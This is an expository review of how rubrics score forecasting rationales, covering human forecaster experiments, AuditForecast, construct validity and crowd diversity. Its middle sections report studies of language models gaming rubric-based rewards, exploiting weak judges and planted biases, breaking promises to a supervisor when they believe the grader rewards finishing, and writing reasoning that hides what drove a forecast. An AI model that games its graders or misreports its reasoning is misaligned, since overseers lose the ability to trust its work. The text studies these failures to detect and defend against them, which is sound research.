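The Good Judgment Project ran a similar comparison with human forecasters in its final year. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) describes the experiment, which included the forecasters mentioned earlier whose rationales grew longer when they were judged on process. Forecasters all received the same CHAMPS KNOW training and were then randomly assigned to be judged on accuracy, on process or on both equally. They worked on up to 137 questions over ten months.

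Half of the process score resembled a rubric found by search. The researchers used three years of data to find which activities correlated with accuracy, then scored people on four of them: how often they forecast, how many links they included, how many news stories they opened and how many longer comments they wrote. The other half came from fellow forecasters' ratings of each person's rationales.

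The researchers averaged the forecasts in each group and computed Brier scores on the scale from 0 to 2. The group judged on accuracy scored 0.28, the group judged on process scored 0.33, and the group judged on both scored 0.30. The activities had been associated with accuracy in earlier years, but rewarding them produced less accurate forecasts than rewarding accuracy itself. This gap is clearer than the one reported earlier for individual forecasters, perhaps because averaging removes much of the individual error and because the earlier figures left out people who wrote few rationales.

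Chang and colleagues expected process scores to help forecasters at first, by steering them away from common mistakes, but to hold them back later, by discouraging experimentation. They also expected people who had to defend their thinking to put more of their tacit knowledge into words others could use. So the group with the worst forecasts might still provide the best material for writing a rubric.

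The experiment tested only one kind of process score, and half of that score measured effort more than reasoning. A better score might have worked. Language models also differ from the volunteers and can practice on thousands of questions. Judging people by results does not always help either. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation supervised by the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, found that accountability generally did not improve judgments on highly random tasks and sometimes made them worse.

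### Building the steps into the procedure

A developer who wants a model to start from a base rate can also simply require it. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, do this with AuditForecast, a procedure for existing models that needs no training. The model first chooses a quantitative way to estimate a starting probability and looks up the numbers it needs. It then lists factors that the estimate leaves out and gives each one a multiplier, which is above 1 if the factor makes the event more likely and below 1 if it makes it less likely. The final probability comes from a formula:

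final odds = starting odds × multiplier 1 × multiplier 2 × …

Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. If governments signed half of similar agreements on time, the starting odds are 1. If the missing bill multiplies those odds by 0.25, the final odds are 0.25, or a probability of 0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 20%.

If the model also lists the missing budget line, with a multiplier of 0.5, the probability falls to 11%. But if both are missing for the same reason, such as a government that has not yet started the legal process, the model has counted one piece of evidence twice. AuditForecast therefore has the model merge or drop factors that share a cause. The model must also drop any factor that the starting probability already includes.

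With GPT-5.4, this procedure scored 0.123 on Polymarket questions (lower is better), compared with 0.134 for an ordinary search agent using the same model and 0.149 for the market price. On questions from Kalshi, another prediction market, the scores were 0.087, 0.103 and 0.106. The procedure also improved on the ordinary agent with two other models, although both did worse than the market on Kalshi. Tests of the individual steps used only 37 events. Removing the check for shared causes, for example, worsened the score from 0.076 to 0.082, but that difference is too small to trust with so few events.

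Schoenegger and colleagues, by contrast, found that telling models to reason in a Bayesian way made their forecasts worse. AuditForecast uses Bayesian reasoning too, but its models are newer, can search for evidence and don't have to combine the factors by intuition.

AuditForecast also records every step. Cao and colleagues had a language model review the factors in stock-price forecasts. It judged that 73% of the multipliers pointed in the right direction and 66% were about the right size. Most of the rest were too strong. The model already knew the outcomes, so hindsight may have affected these figures.

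Requiring a step guarantees only that the model performs it. AuditForecast can make a model assign a multiplier to the missing bill, but the model still has to decide whether to use 0.25 or 0.5. Many of the test questions asked whether a price would cross some threshold, and standard formulas give a good starting probability for those. No such formula exists for the trade agreement, so the forecast would depend more on the model's judgment of which past agreements are similar and how much the missing bill matters.

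## How models game a rubric

A model that has to state a base rate can state one without using it in its forecast, and a rubric reward encourages this if the judge gives credit for it. This is rubric gaming, which raises the score without improving the quality it is meant to measure. It takes two forms. A model can exploit the judge by getting credit for a criterion that its rationale does not meet. It can also exploit the rubric by meeting a criterion in a way that does not improve the forecast or makes it worse.

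### Four rewrites of one rationale

Suppose a model answers the trade-agreement question with "Ministers call the deal close. 90%." Its rubric asks whether the forecaster uses a base rate, updates on evidence and considers the case against the forecast. After some training, the model might write any of these:

| Rewrite | Problem |
|---|---|
| "Governments sign about half of these agreements on time. Ministers call this one close. 90%." | The base rate has no effect on the forecast |
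| "I started at 91%. There is no bill in parliament, so I'm at 90%." | The update is only a token one |
| "Some legislators object to the tariff clause, but too few to block it. 90%." | The model invented the objection |
| "Governments sign about half of these agreements on time. Parliament's list of bills has nothing on this one, and neither does the budget. 20%." | None |

If the true chance is 20%, only the last rewrite improves the expected Brier score, however many points a judge gives the other three.

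The wording of a criterion determines whether the judge or the rubric is at fault. If the criterion is "uses a base rate to reach the forecast", the first rewrite fails it, and a judge who passes the rewrite is wrong. If the criterion is only "refers to a base rate", the rewrite meets it, so the fault is in the rubric and even a better judge would pass the rewrite. Similarly, the token update meets a criterion about revising an estimate but not one about updating in proportion to the evidence. The invented objection is harder to catch without a search log because it reads just like a real one.

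A researcher can tell these cases apart by having a stronger judge apply the same rubric and measuring quality without the rubric. If only the training judge's score rises, the model is probably exploiting the judge. If the stronger judge's score rises too but quality does not, the model is exploiting the rubric. When the model has really improved, all three rise.

### Exploiting the judge

The experiments that measure gaming most directly come from outside forecasting. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions, with a separate rubric for each question. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and others used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies then graded the answers with the same rubrics, but their grades were not used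 in training.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated the share that all three checking models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge lost a quarter of its earlier gain between steps 200 and 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge kept improving. Part of the rise in rejections could still have come from real improvements running out, which would leave the judge's random mistakes as a larger share of the new credits.

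The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size, which are easy to imagine in forecasting:

- The answer met only part of the criterion (36%). A judge might accept "no bill yet" when the criterion also asks where the forecaster looked.
- The judge filled in something that the answer left out (35%). It might assume that a forecast of 50% came from a base rate.
- The answer was merely on the right topic (29%). A minister's speech about spending might count as a line in the budget.

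The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but the different kinds of mistakes occurred in nearly the same proportions. The top score on the experienced analyst's criterion requires a finding, a place, a date and an effect on the forecast, so it would be especially vulnerable to a judge that gives credit for meeting only some of these requirements.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern using two measures. The first is the gap between the training judge's score and a stronger judge's score. The second is the share of criteria that are over-credited, meaning that the training judge passes them and the stronger judge does not. For example, if the training judge passes 72 of 100 criteria and the stronger judge passes 28 of those and no others, the gap is 44 points and the over-credited share is 44%.

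The researchers got similar numbers when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions. The training judge's score rose to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then fell. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. Strictness alone would lower the stronger judge's scores throughout, but it would not make them fall while the training judge's rose. The stronger judge could still have become increasingly biased against the trained model's style, so the researchers also looked at the answers. Late in training, these were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

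### Planting a bias on purpose

Ordinary judges have many biases, so it is hard to tell which one a model is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore introduced biases deliberately. Their training environment, CHERRL, adds a bonus of 0.5 to the ordinary rubric score whenever an answer contains a chosen feature. It records the two separately, so the researchers can see when the model starts optimizing for the bonus instead of better answers.

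A 4-billion-parameter model was trained with one planted bias at a time. Gaming appeared in six of the eight settings, and the table shows the training step at which the gaming began.

| Feature that earns the bonus | Instruction-following tasks | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Certain words | 116 | 91 |
| A phrase of blessing | No gaming | 68 |
| A particular format | 301 | No gaming |
| Praise for the answer itself | 478 | 460 |

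Models began exploiting a feature sooner if it already tended to appear in good answers. On the instruction-following tasks, the odds of finding the chosen words were 1.09 times as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones during the first 60 steps. For self-praise, the ratio was 0.53, and gaming began about 360 steps later. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern is worrying for forecasting because words such as "average" and "last" tend to accompany real comparison classes. If a judge rewarded these words too readily, models might exploit it early.

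Gaming also left the model with a lower HealthBench score than it had before training. It scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

### Exploiting the rubric

Even an accurate judge can reward worse answers. In the medical run with the stronger training judge, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three checking models compare answers from before and after training. The checking models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but chose the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

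The likely reason is that about 90% of the weight in these rubrics was for things an answer should contain. Less than 9% was for checking whether claims were true or for things to avoid, so a model could gain points by adding material even if it was wrong. The study did not test this explanation by changing the weights. The judgments made without a rubric also came from language models, which may not share a doctor's priorities.

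Forecasting rubrics can have the same imbalance. A model rewarded for the six behaviours that Turtel and colleagues counted could earn full marks by adding six sentences. SEIPH is less exposed to this because its judge also checks for repeated sources and pointless searches, although its agents still wrote more after training.

### Learning what the grader rewards

A model might also learn to work out what its grader rewards and then do that, rather than discovering rewarded phrases one at a time. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other's,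 these preferences were reversed. They then gave each copy coding tasks in which it had to choose between finishing the work and keeping a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preference changed the rate by 16 percentage points early in training and by 78 points later. The version from later in training also sided more with the grader on coding style, though the trend varied in size between tests.

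This experiment didn't involve forecasting, but its result matters for anyone who uses a rubric to reward a forecaster. When the rubric is right, a model that reasons carefully to get a high score from its judge looks the same as one that reasons carefully to forecast well. The difference may appear only when the rubric is wrong or the model believes that no judge will read its work.

### Stronger judges and more judges

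In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, replacing the weak judge with the stronger one reduced the loss of overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science, but the trained models' answers were still worse than before training. A judge that is too weak may not be worth using. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) tested how much information scores for AI agents' work add beyond whether the agents succeeded and what it cost. Scores from four judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters added no detectable information, while scores from a judge with 32 billion added some.

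Several judges can also score the same work. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), which describes a forecasting system, has each judge score every step without knowing the outcome and then takes the median. Suppose each of three judges wrongly passes 20% of faulty rationales. If their mistakes are independent, at least two of them will wrongly pass the same rationale about 10% of the time:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

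If the judges all make the same mistakes, the rate stays at 20%. Since the weak and strong judges above failed in such similar ways, the real benefit is probably somewhere in between. Training also reinforces any answer that fools the majority. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) cites earlier research in which combining several reward models reduced gaming but did not eliminate it.

### Dropping criteria at random

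*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes gaming as overfitting to a single rubric. Yang, Guo and colleagues try to prevent this by randomly leaving some criteria out of the reward at each training step, so that a trick that satisfies one criterion raises the reward only some of the time. The table shows averages for their 8-billion-parameter model late in training.

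| Criteria dropped | Medicine: stronger judge's score | Medicine: over-credited | Science: stronger judge's score | Science: over-credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 40.4% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 37.2% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

The method requires almost no extra resources, but it only slows the decline. With half the criteria dropped, the stronger judge's score in science still fell 16 points from its peak. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than dropping none, perhaps because too few remained to cover all aspects of quality. Each result comes from a single training run.

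Near-duplicate criteria make random dropping less effective. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being absent, both are absent only 25% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raised the stronger judge's scores further. This overlap would matter in a forecasting rubric that lists "uses a base rate" and "compares with past cases" separately. Random dropping would be worth testing on a rubric like SEIPH, which gives a model an especially steady target because it applies the same fifteen criteria to every question.

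### Repairing the rubric before training

Developers can also look for loopholes before training starts. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which one language model writes a bad answer that earns full marks, a second confirms that the answer is bad, and a third rewrites the rubric so that the answer loses points. This repeats for up to seven rounds. For the trade agreement, the first model might submit the rationale with the unused base rate, and the third would then change the rubric to require that the base rate affect the forecast.

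On nine sets of paired answers to general questions, the repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt and 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible loopholes instead of writing an actual bad answer. Models trained on the repaired rubrics also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that controlled for length or style. This is only indirect evidence of less gaming, because the researchers did not measure over-crediting during training.

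The system depends on a model that can detect bad answers, which is easy when an answer places Paris in Asia but much harder when a rationale gives a plausible reason for saying 60% instead of 40%. Repairs made before training also cannot cover every exploit that will appear during it. To address this, Fan and Yoon keep revising the criteria in their medical system during training, in response to the model's errors.

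It is hard to say how vulnerable rubrics are in general. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests model-written rubrics on tasks that have no valid answer, where an honest response has to admit this. In 45 difficult cases, dishonest answers could exploit even the best generator's rubrics 36% of the time. But for one generator, the rate ranged from 33% to 76% depending on how the exploits were verified, even though the rubrics, answers and scores stayed the same. Rates from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers verify exploits in the same way.

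### Disqualifying conditions

SEIPH's penalty of −1 for inventing a fact can deter gaming even if the judge rarely notices. Suppose an invented objection would raise a segment's reward by one point on one criterion, from 0.80 to 0.83. If the judge detects it with probability p, the expected reward is:

0.83 × (1 − p) − p

This is below 0.80 whenever p is more than about 2%, so inventing objections would not benefit a model if the judge caught even one in fifty.

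The penalty doesn't deter fabrications that the judge cannot detect, and it doesn't cover unused base rates or updates made only for show, which are poor reasoning but not violations. It is also unclear how much the penalty helped, because the main experiments by Chai and colleagues compare training methods and ways of organizing the agent's work, always with the penalty in place.

### Checking against outcomes

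Forecasts, unlike medical advice, can eventually be checked against what happened. A researcher can score a model's rationales before and after training and compare its Brier scores once the questions resolve. If the rubric score has risen but the Brier score has not improved, either the model is gaming the rubric or the criteria do not matter for accuracy, and in both cases the reward needs to change.

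A rubric has to be checked on forecasts from the trained model, because a sign of skill no longer separates good forecasts from bad ones once every rationale shows it. Only 19% of the tournament rationales that Karvetski and colleagues studied contained statistical reasoning, but a model rewarded for it could include it in every rationale it writes. The same problem affects rubrics tuned on known results. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) proposes adjusting a rubric's wording until a judge's scores match the recorded success of AI agents, then checking it on held-out examples. This is a sensible start, but the agents' behaviour will change once the rubric becomes their reward.

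Checking forecasts against outcomes is slow and noisy, and questions that resolve within weeks cannot show whether a model is gaming its rubric on ten-year forecasts. Outcomes alone also don't show why a model forecasts poorly. One of the SEIPH-trained agents did worse than the untrained model on Polymarket questions, which could be due to gaming, unsuccessful training or chance.

### Reasoning that did not produce the forecast

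Judging a forecasting rationale is harder than judging a medical answer, where the judge grades the advice itself. The rationale is supposed to show how the model reached its number, but it may not. Two studies of forecasting models show how much the written reasoning can differ from the way the model reached its forecast.

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, gave an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model questions along with news articles, then removed articles to see how its forecasts and written reasoning changed. When a removal strongly affected the forecast, the reasoning did not reflect the change 23% of the time. Across all cases, the effect on the forecast had a correlation of only 0.22 with the change in the reasoning. The reasoning was incomplete but still had some value. When the researchers inserted fabricated articles, it failed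 to disclose their influence only 2.9% of the time.

The researchers also required a larger version of the model to answer before it had written any reasoning. Its immediate answers and confidence were mostly the same as its final ones, and reasoning made it only slightly more accurate. If a model largely settles on a forecast before it starts writing, a rubric could improve the explanation without changing the forecast.

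Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, told nine models to forecast past events as if they knew nothing after the start of 2023. Of the explanations from models trained to reason at length, 98.8% contained no reference to events after that date. Yet these models forecast much better on events from before their training data ended than on later ones. On the same questions from late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered the period, had a Brier score of 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended earlier, scored 0.204. The two models did about equally well on events that neither could have known about. A judge reading DeepSeek's explanations would have seen little sign of its advantage on the 2024 questions.

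Li and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning teaches models to justify answers they already have, but they tested only three models trained to reason, and the six they compared them with differed in many other ways. Training a model on its written reasoning can make that reasoning reveal less about how the model reaches its answers.

A researcher can test a rationale by changing the evidence, as judgment analysis does with human experts. If the model's stated reason for lowering its forecast to 20% is the missing bill, the researcher can add a bill to the search results and run the forecast again. An unchanged forecast would suggest that the missing bill was not the real reason. This test is easier with a model than with an analyst, who would remember her first answer. But it requires at least one extra run for each piece of evidence, and the result can be ambiguous. The forecast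 might stay at 20% because the missing budget line alone was enough to justify it.

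## What a fixed rubric leaves out

A rubric can give the wrong score even if nobody games it. An honest forecaster may reason well in a way the criteria do not cover, so the rubric measures only part of her judgment.

Specialists in testing call this construct underrepresentation. The National Council on Measurement in Education's *Assessment Glossary* defines a construct as the concept or characteristic that a test is designed to measure. For a forecasting rubric, the construct is good judgment about uncertain events. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick says a test underrepresents its construct when it is too narrow to include important parts of it. He contrasts this with construct-irrelevant variance, which is variation in scores caused by something other than the construct, as when hard wording in a test of subject knowledge penalizes poor readers. An example from forecasting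 is the credit that human readers gave to long rationales. Messick expects every assessment to have both problems.

Adding criteria helps only up to a point. Karvetski and colleagues wrote sixty markers and still describe them as a first-generation, non-exhaustive set.

### The broken leg

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. Anyone who hears that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Its designers left out broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the data.

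The broken-leg problem can also arise with a trade agreement. Suppose parliament has passed the bill and the budget includes the money, but this morning a court in the partner country barred its government from signing treaties until next year, so the true chance of a signature is 2%. The table shows how two rationales score on the earlier three-criterion rubric, which gives a weight of 3 to separating announcements from action, 2 to using a base rate and 1 to giving a number that follows from the argument.

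| Rationale | Rubric score | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| "Parliament passed the bill on 3 March, this year's budget has the money, and governments sign 90% of agreements at this stage. 90%." | 6 ÷ 6 = 1 | 0.79 |
| "A court has barred the partner government from signing treaties until next year. 2%." | 1 ÷ 6 = 0.17 | 0.02 |

Checking the rubric against outcomes might not reveal the problem, because if one question in fifty contains a fact like this, the rubric can still work well on the other 49. But a forecaster who always misses such facts loses an average of about 0.015 per question (0.77 ÷ 50), roughly what models gained from being prompted to start with a base rate.

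The main objection to letting people override a rubric is that they see exceptions where there are none. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges in a large US city who decide which defendants to release before trial. An algorithm estimates the risk that a defendant will miss court or face a new arrest, and judges can override its recommendation. The researchers compared misconduct under each judge with their estimate of what it would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done at least as well by overriding it at random.

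The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for similar defendants, so their advantage probably came from information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, these judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the less successful judges put more weight on factors such as race. The less successful judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had committed a serious violent offence while on release, even though that case had little to do with the defendants they detained.

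Bail cases resemble one another more than forecasting questions do, so decisive facts that no criterion anticipates may be more common in forecasting. The bail study is still a good reason not to trust every expert who claims to have found such a fact.

### A sound method that looks wrong

Suppose a forecaster writes: "My statistical model says 12%. Its Brier score on the last 300 agreements was 0.09, so I have not adjusted it." The rubric would give this rationale little beyond the point for a number that follows from the argument, because it doesn't mention ministers, a bill or a base rate. Yet the model's record on 300 agreements is better evidence of skill than anything in the rubric.

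In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 language models for probabilities on prediction-market questions, trained a neural network to combine their answers, and searched for simple formulas that imitated the network. One formula subtracts Claude Haiku's probability from Gemini Pro's and converts the difference into a forecast, which is 50% when the two models agree. On 94 questions that resolved after the models' training data ended, the formula had a Brier score of 0.243, compared with 0.313 for the average of all 15 models.

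No sensible rubric would give this method credit for its reasoning, and it may not deserve much. The formula can never go below 27% or above 73%, so its success may come mostly from avoiding extreme forecasts. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

A judge who sees only a forecaster's rationale cannot easily tell an unfamiliar good method from an unfamiliar bad one, and there are probably more bad ones. Giving both low scores is reasonable when a manager is grading a forecaster they don't know. Low scores do more harm in training, because the model may abandon an unusual method before any outcome shows whether it works.

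### Mistakes that experts share

A rubric can also be wrong because the experts are wrong, even if it covers their method fully. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock found that political specialists barely beat chance and did not beat even crude rules that extend past trends. Those who explained events through one big idea did worse than those who drew on many. A rubric based on interviews with confident specialists might therefore reward a tidy theory of how governments behave. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), Alur, Stadie and colleagues summarize later research as also showing that subject experts are often poor forecasters, even in their own field.

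Agreement between experts does not rule this out, because they may have copied one another. An analyst who is wrong along with everyone else risks less embarrassment than one who is wrong alone. Ban and Mansour describe earlier research in which financial analysts changed their forecasts almost in unison after major events. The analysts could have been herding or responding sensibly to the same news. In either case, ten analysts who agree are not ten independent sources for a criterion.

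Using a model as the judge may not help, since models may learn people's biases from human writing. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared the biases of three older models with those of people on Metaculus before ChatGPT's release. Both groups overestimated the chance of technological events by 25 percentage points and of geopolitical events by 7. Across five subjects, the two sets of biases correlated at 0.87.

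This is only weak evidence that the models inherited human mistakes, because it covers just five subjects and the human figure for technology comes from 16 questions. People and models also forecast many of the same events. If unusually few of those events happened, both groups would look too optimistic even if they had reasoned independently.

### Criteria that stop working

The experienced analyst's habit of discounting official statements suits forecasts about trade agreements, but it could be a mistake in forecasts about interest rates. A central bank that signals its next move usually makes it, and it doesn't have to wait for legislation. Under a rubric that always rewards discounting official statements, a forecaster who sensibly trusted the bank's signal would lose points.

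Criteria can also become less useful over time. Ban and Mansour predicted each stock analyst's accuracy from features such as experience, past accuracy and how recent the forecast was, then gave more weight to the better analysts. This reduced errors only slightly on data from 2010 to 2016, whereas two earlier studies had reported reductions of 16% and 29% with similar methods. Ban and Mansour used somewhat different data and methods, but they doubt that this explains such a large gap. The features may have become less predictive, or the earlier results may have been overstated.

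They also describe how analysts' earnings forecasts drifted over three to four decades from slightly too optimistic to mostly too pessimistic. A criterion that rewarded forecasters for lowering analysts' estimates would have been mildly useful at the start of that period and harmful by the end.

The tournament markers have lasted better. Their old weights still worked nearly as well on the 2025 questions, perhaps because Karvetski and colleagues deliberately kept the markers general. However, the test covered only the combined score, so individual markers could have stopped working without anyone noticing.

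### What uniform reasoning costs a crowd

A rubric that improves forecasters' average score can still make their combined forecast worse. Suppose three people forecast an event at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.64, 0.36 and 0.16, an average of 0.387. The mean of their forecasts is 0.4, which scores 0.36. If they all adopt the same rubric and forecast 0.39, each scores 0.372, which is better than the old average, but their mean forecast also scores 0.372, which is worse than 0.36.

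Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, state the identity behind this. Write m for the mean forecast and y for the outcome:

(m − y)² = average of (p − y)² − average of (p − m)²

The crowd's score equals the average individual score minus a diversity term, which measures how far the forecasts spread around their mean. The identity follows from writing p − y as (p − m) + (m − y), squaring it and averaging over the forecasters. The cross term vanishes because the differences from the mean add up to zero. In the example, the diversity term is (0.04 + 0 + 0.04) ÷ 3 = 0.027, and 0.387 − 0.027 = 0.36. When all three forecast 0.39, the diversity term is zero.

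Douven warns that one cannot conclude from the identity alone that a more diverse crowd is more accurate, because changing the spread of forecasts usually changes the individual errors too. If the three forecasts were 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, the diversity term would rise to 0.06 and the average individual score would worsen to 0.42, leaving the crowd's score at 0.36.

The example also depends on the outcome. If the event had not happened, three forecasts of 0.39 would have beaten a mean of 0.4. Over many questions, what matters is whether the forecasters' mistakes cancel out. Suppose each of three forecasters typically misses the true chance by 20 points, in independent directions. A shared rubric reduces this to 15 points but gives their mistakes a correlation of ρ. The error term for their mean is then:

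0.15² × (1 + 2ρ) ÷ 3

| | Error term, one forecaster | Error term, mean of three |
|---|---|---|
| Different methods, independent mistakes | 0.040 | 0.013 |
| Shared rubric, correlation of 0.2 | 0.023 | 0.011 |
| Shared rubric, correlation of 0.8 | 0.023 | 0.020 |

The rubric helps every individual, but it harms the crowd once the correlation exceeds about 0.4.

Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. That figure overstates how much the models shared mistakes, because it measures errors against outcomes, and the luck in an outcome is the same for every forecaster. Suppose each event has a true chance of 20%, and two models independently forecast either 0% or 40%. Their mistakes are unrelated, but their errors against outcomes would still have a correlation of 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.04) = 0.80. All three models also overestimated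 the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average, which is better evidence of a shared mistake.

Aitchison and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing models' forecasts with one another. On 113 questions, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave forecasts close to Gemini 3 Pro's, while Grok 4 and a model with extra training in forecasting differed more. The researchers then tried every combination of five forecasts from these models, with at most three from any one. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered the best combination's score by 1.7 points, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, although Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model by itself. The researchers chose and scored the combination on the same questions and gave no margins of error, so the exact figures are uncertain.

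Other evidence also suggests that forecasts improve when they draw on different sources. Alur and colleagues' system was less accurate than market prices on a set of 1,610 questions, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the market alone. Xu and colleagues report that discussion improved forecasts in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of the same model.

These studies show that differences between forecasters are valuable, but they don't show that a shared rubric removes those differences. A rubric scores the method, not the forecast itself, so much of the disagreement might remain. A researcher could test this by training several models with and without the same rubric and comparing how closely their forecasts agree in each case.

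### Making room for other reasoning

A rubric writer could add an open-ended criterion, such as "The rationale identifies a relevant fact that no other criterion covers and explains its effect on the forecast." Even with a weight of 3, this would raise the score of the rationale about the court ruling only to (1 + 3) ÷ 9 = 0.44. The rubric would also need a rule that sets aside the unmet criteria when a verified fact settles the question, which would give 4 ÷ 4 = 1. The forecaster who missed the ruling would still score 1, because nothing in that rationale reveals the omission. A judge who compared all the day's rationales on the question could notice the omission.

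An open-ended criterion could also reward facts just for being unusual. When Alur and colleagues had a model read several forecasts and combine them into one, it did worse than a simple average because it gave outliers too much weight. Having a model look for disagreements and run searches to resolve them worked better. The judge should likewise check the unusual fact, using only sources from before the forecast date. If there is no unusual fact, the criterion should count as not applicable, so that forecasters have no reason to invent one.

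Letting an expert override the result is riskier, given the record of the bail judges, but a few good catches can outweigh many mistakes. Noticing two court rulings like the one above lowers the total Brier score by 2 × 0.77 = 1.54. Wrongly moving a correct forecast of 20% to 60% raises it by 0.16 on average, so an expert could make nine such mistakes for every two catches and still improve the total. An organization could record each override with its reason, score it once the question resolves, and continue to allow overrides only from people whose overrides help. Reasons that repeatedly improve forecasts could become new criteria.

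Separate rubrics for each domain, which Echo uses, would fix the central-bank problem but leave less data for checking each rubric. The tournament archive has 368 yes-or-no questions, so eight domains would average 46 each. It is easier to keep general criteria and change only the definitions, so that a signal from a central bank counts as action. Neither approach restores diversity among forecasters answering the same question. To restore it, a developer could train models on different rubrics or give them different evidence, which Xu and colleagues report helps to prevent herding.

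Scheduled revision is necessary because graders' criteria drift and the world changes. Messick treats validation as a continuing process because it is always an open question whether scores keep their meaning for other people and settings. Revising every few months would mean reacting to luck in a small number of outcomes, so it makes more sense to check the rubric against each year's resolved questions and change a criterion only when enough evidence has built up. For ten-year forecasts, that evidence will always come from forecasts made at least ten years earlier.

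The safest use of a rubric is to screen out weak work. This also avoids relying on the markers to separate the best forecasters, which they do poorly. A manager could set a minimum score of, say, 0.4 and treat everything above it as equal, and a developer could cap a training reward at the same level. Forecasters who clear the minimum would then have no incentive to become more alike. But the rationale about the court ruling scored 0.17, so a person should read any low-scoring rationale before it is rejected.
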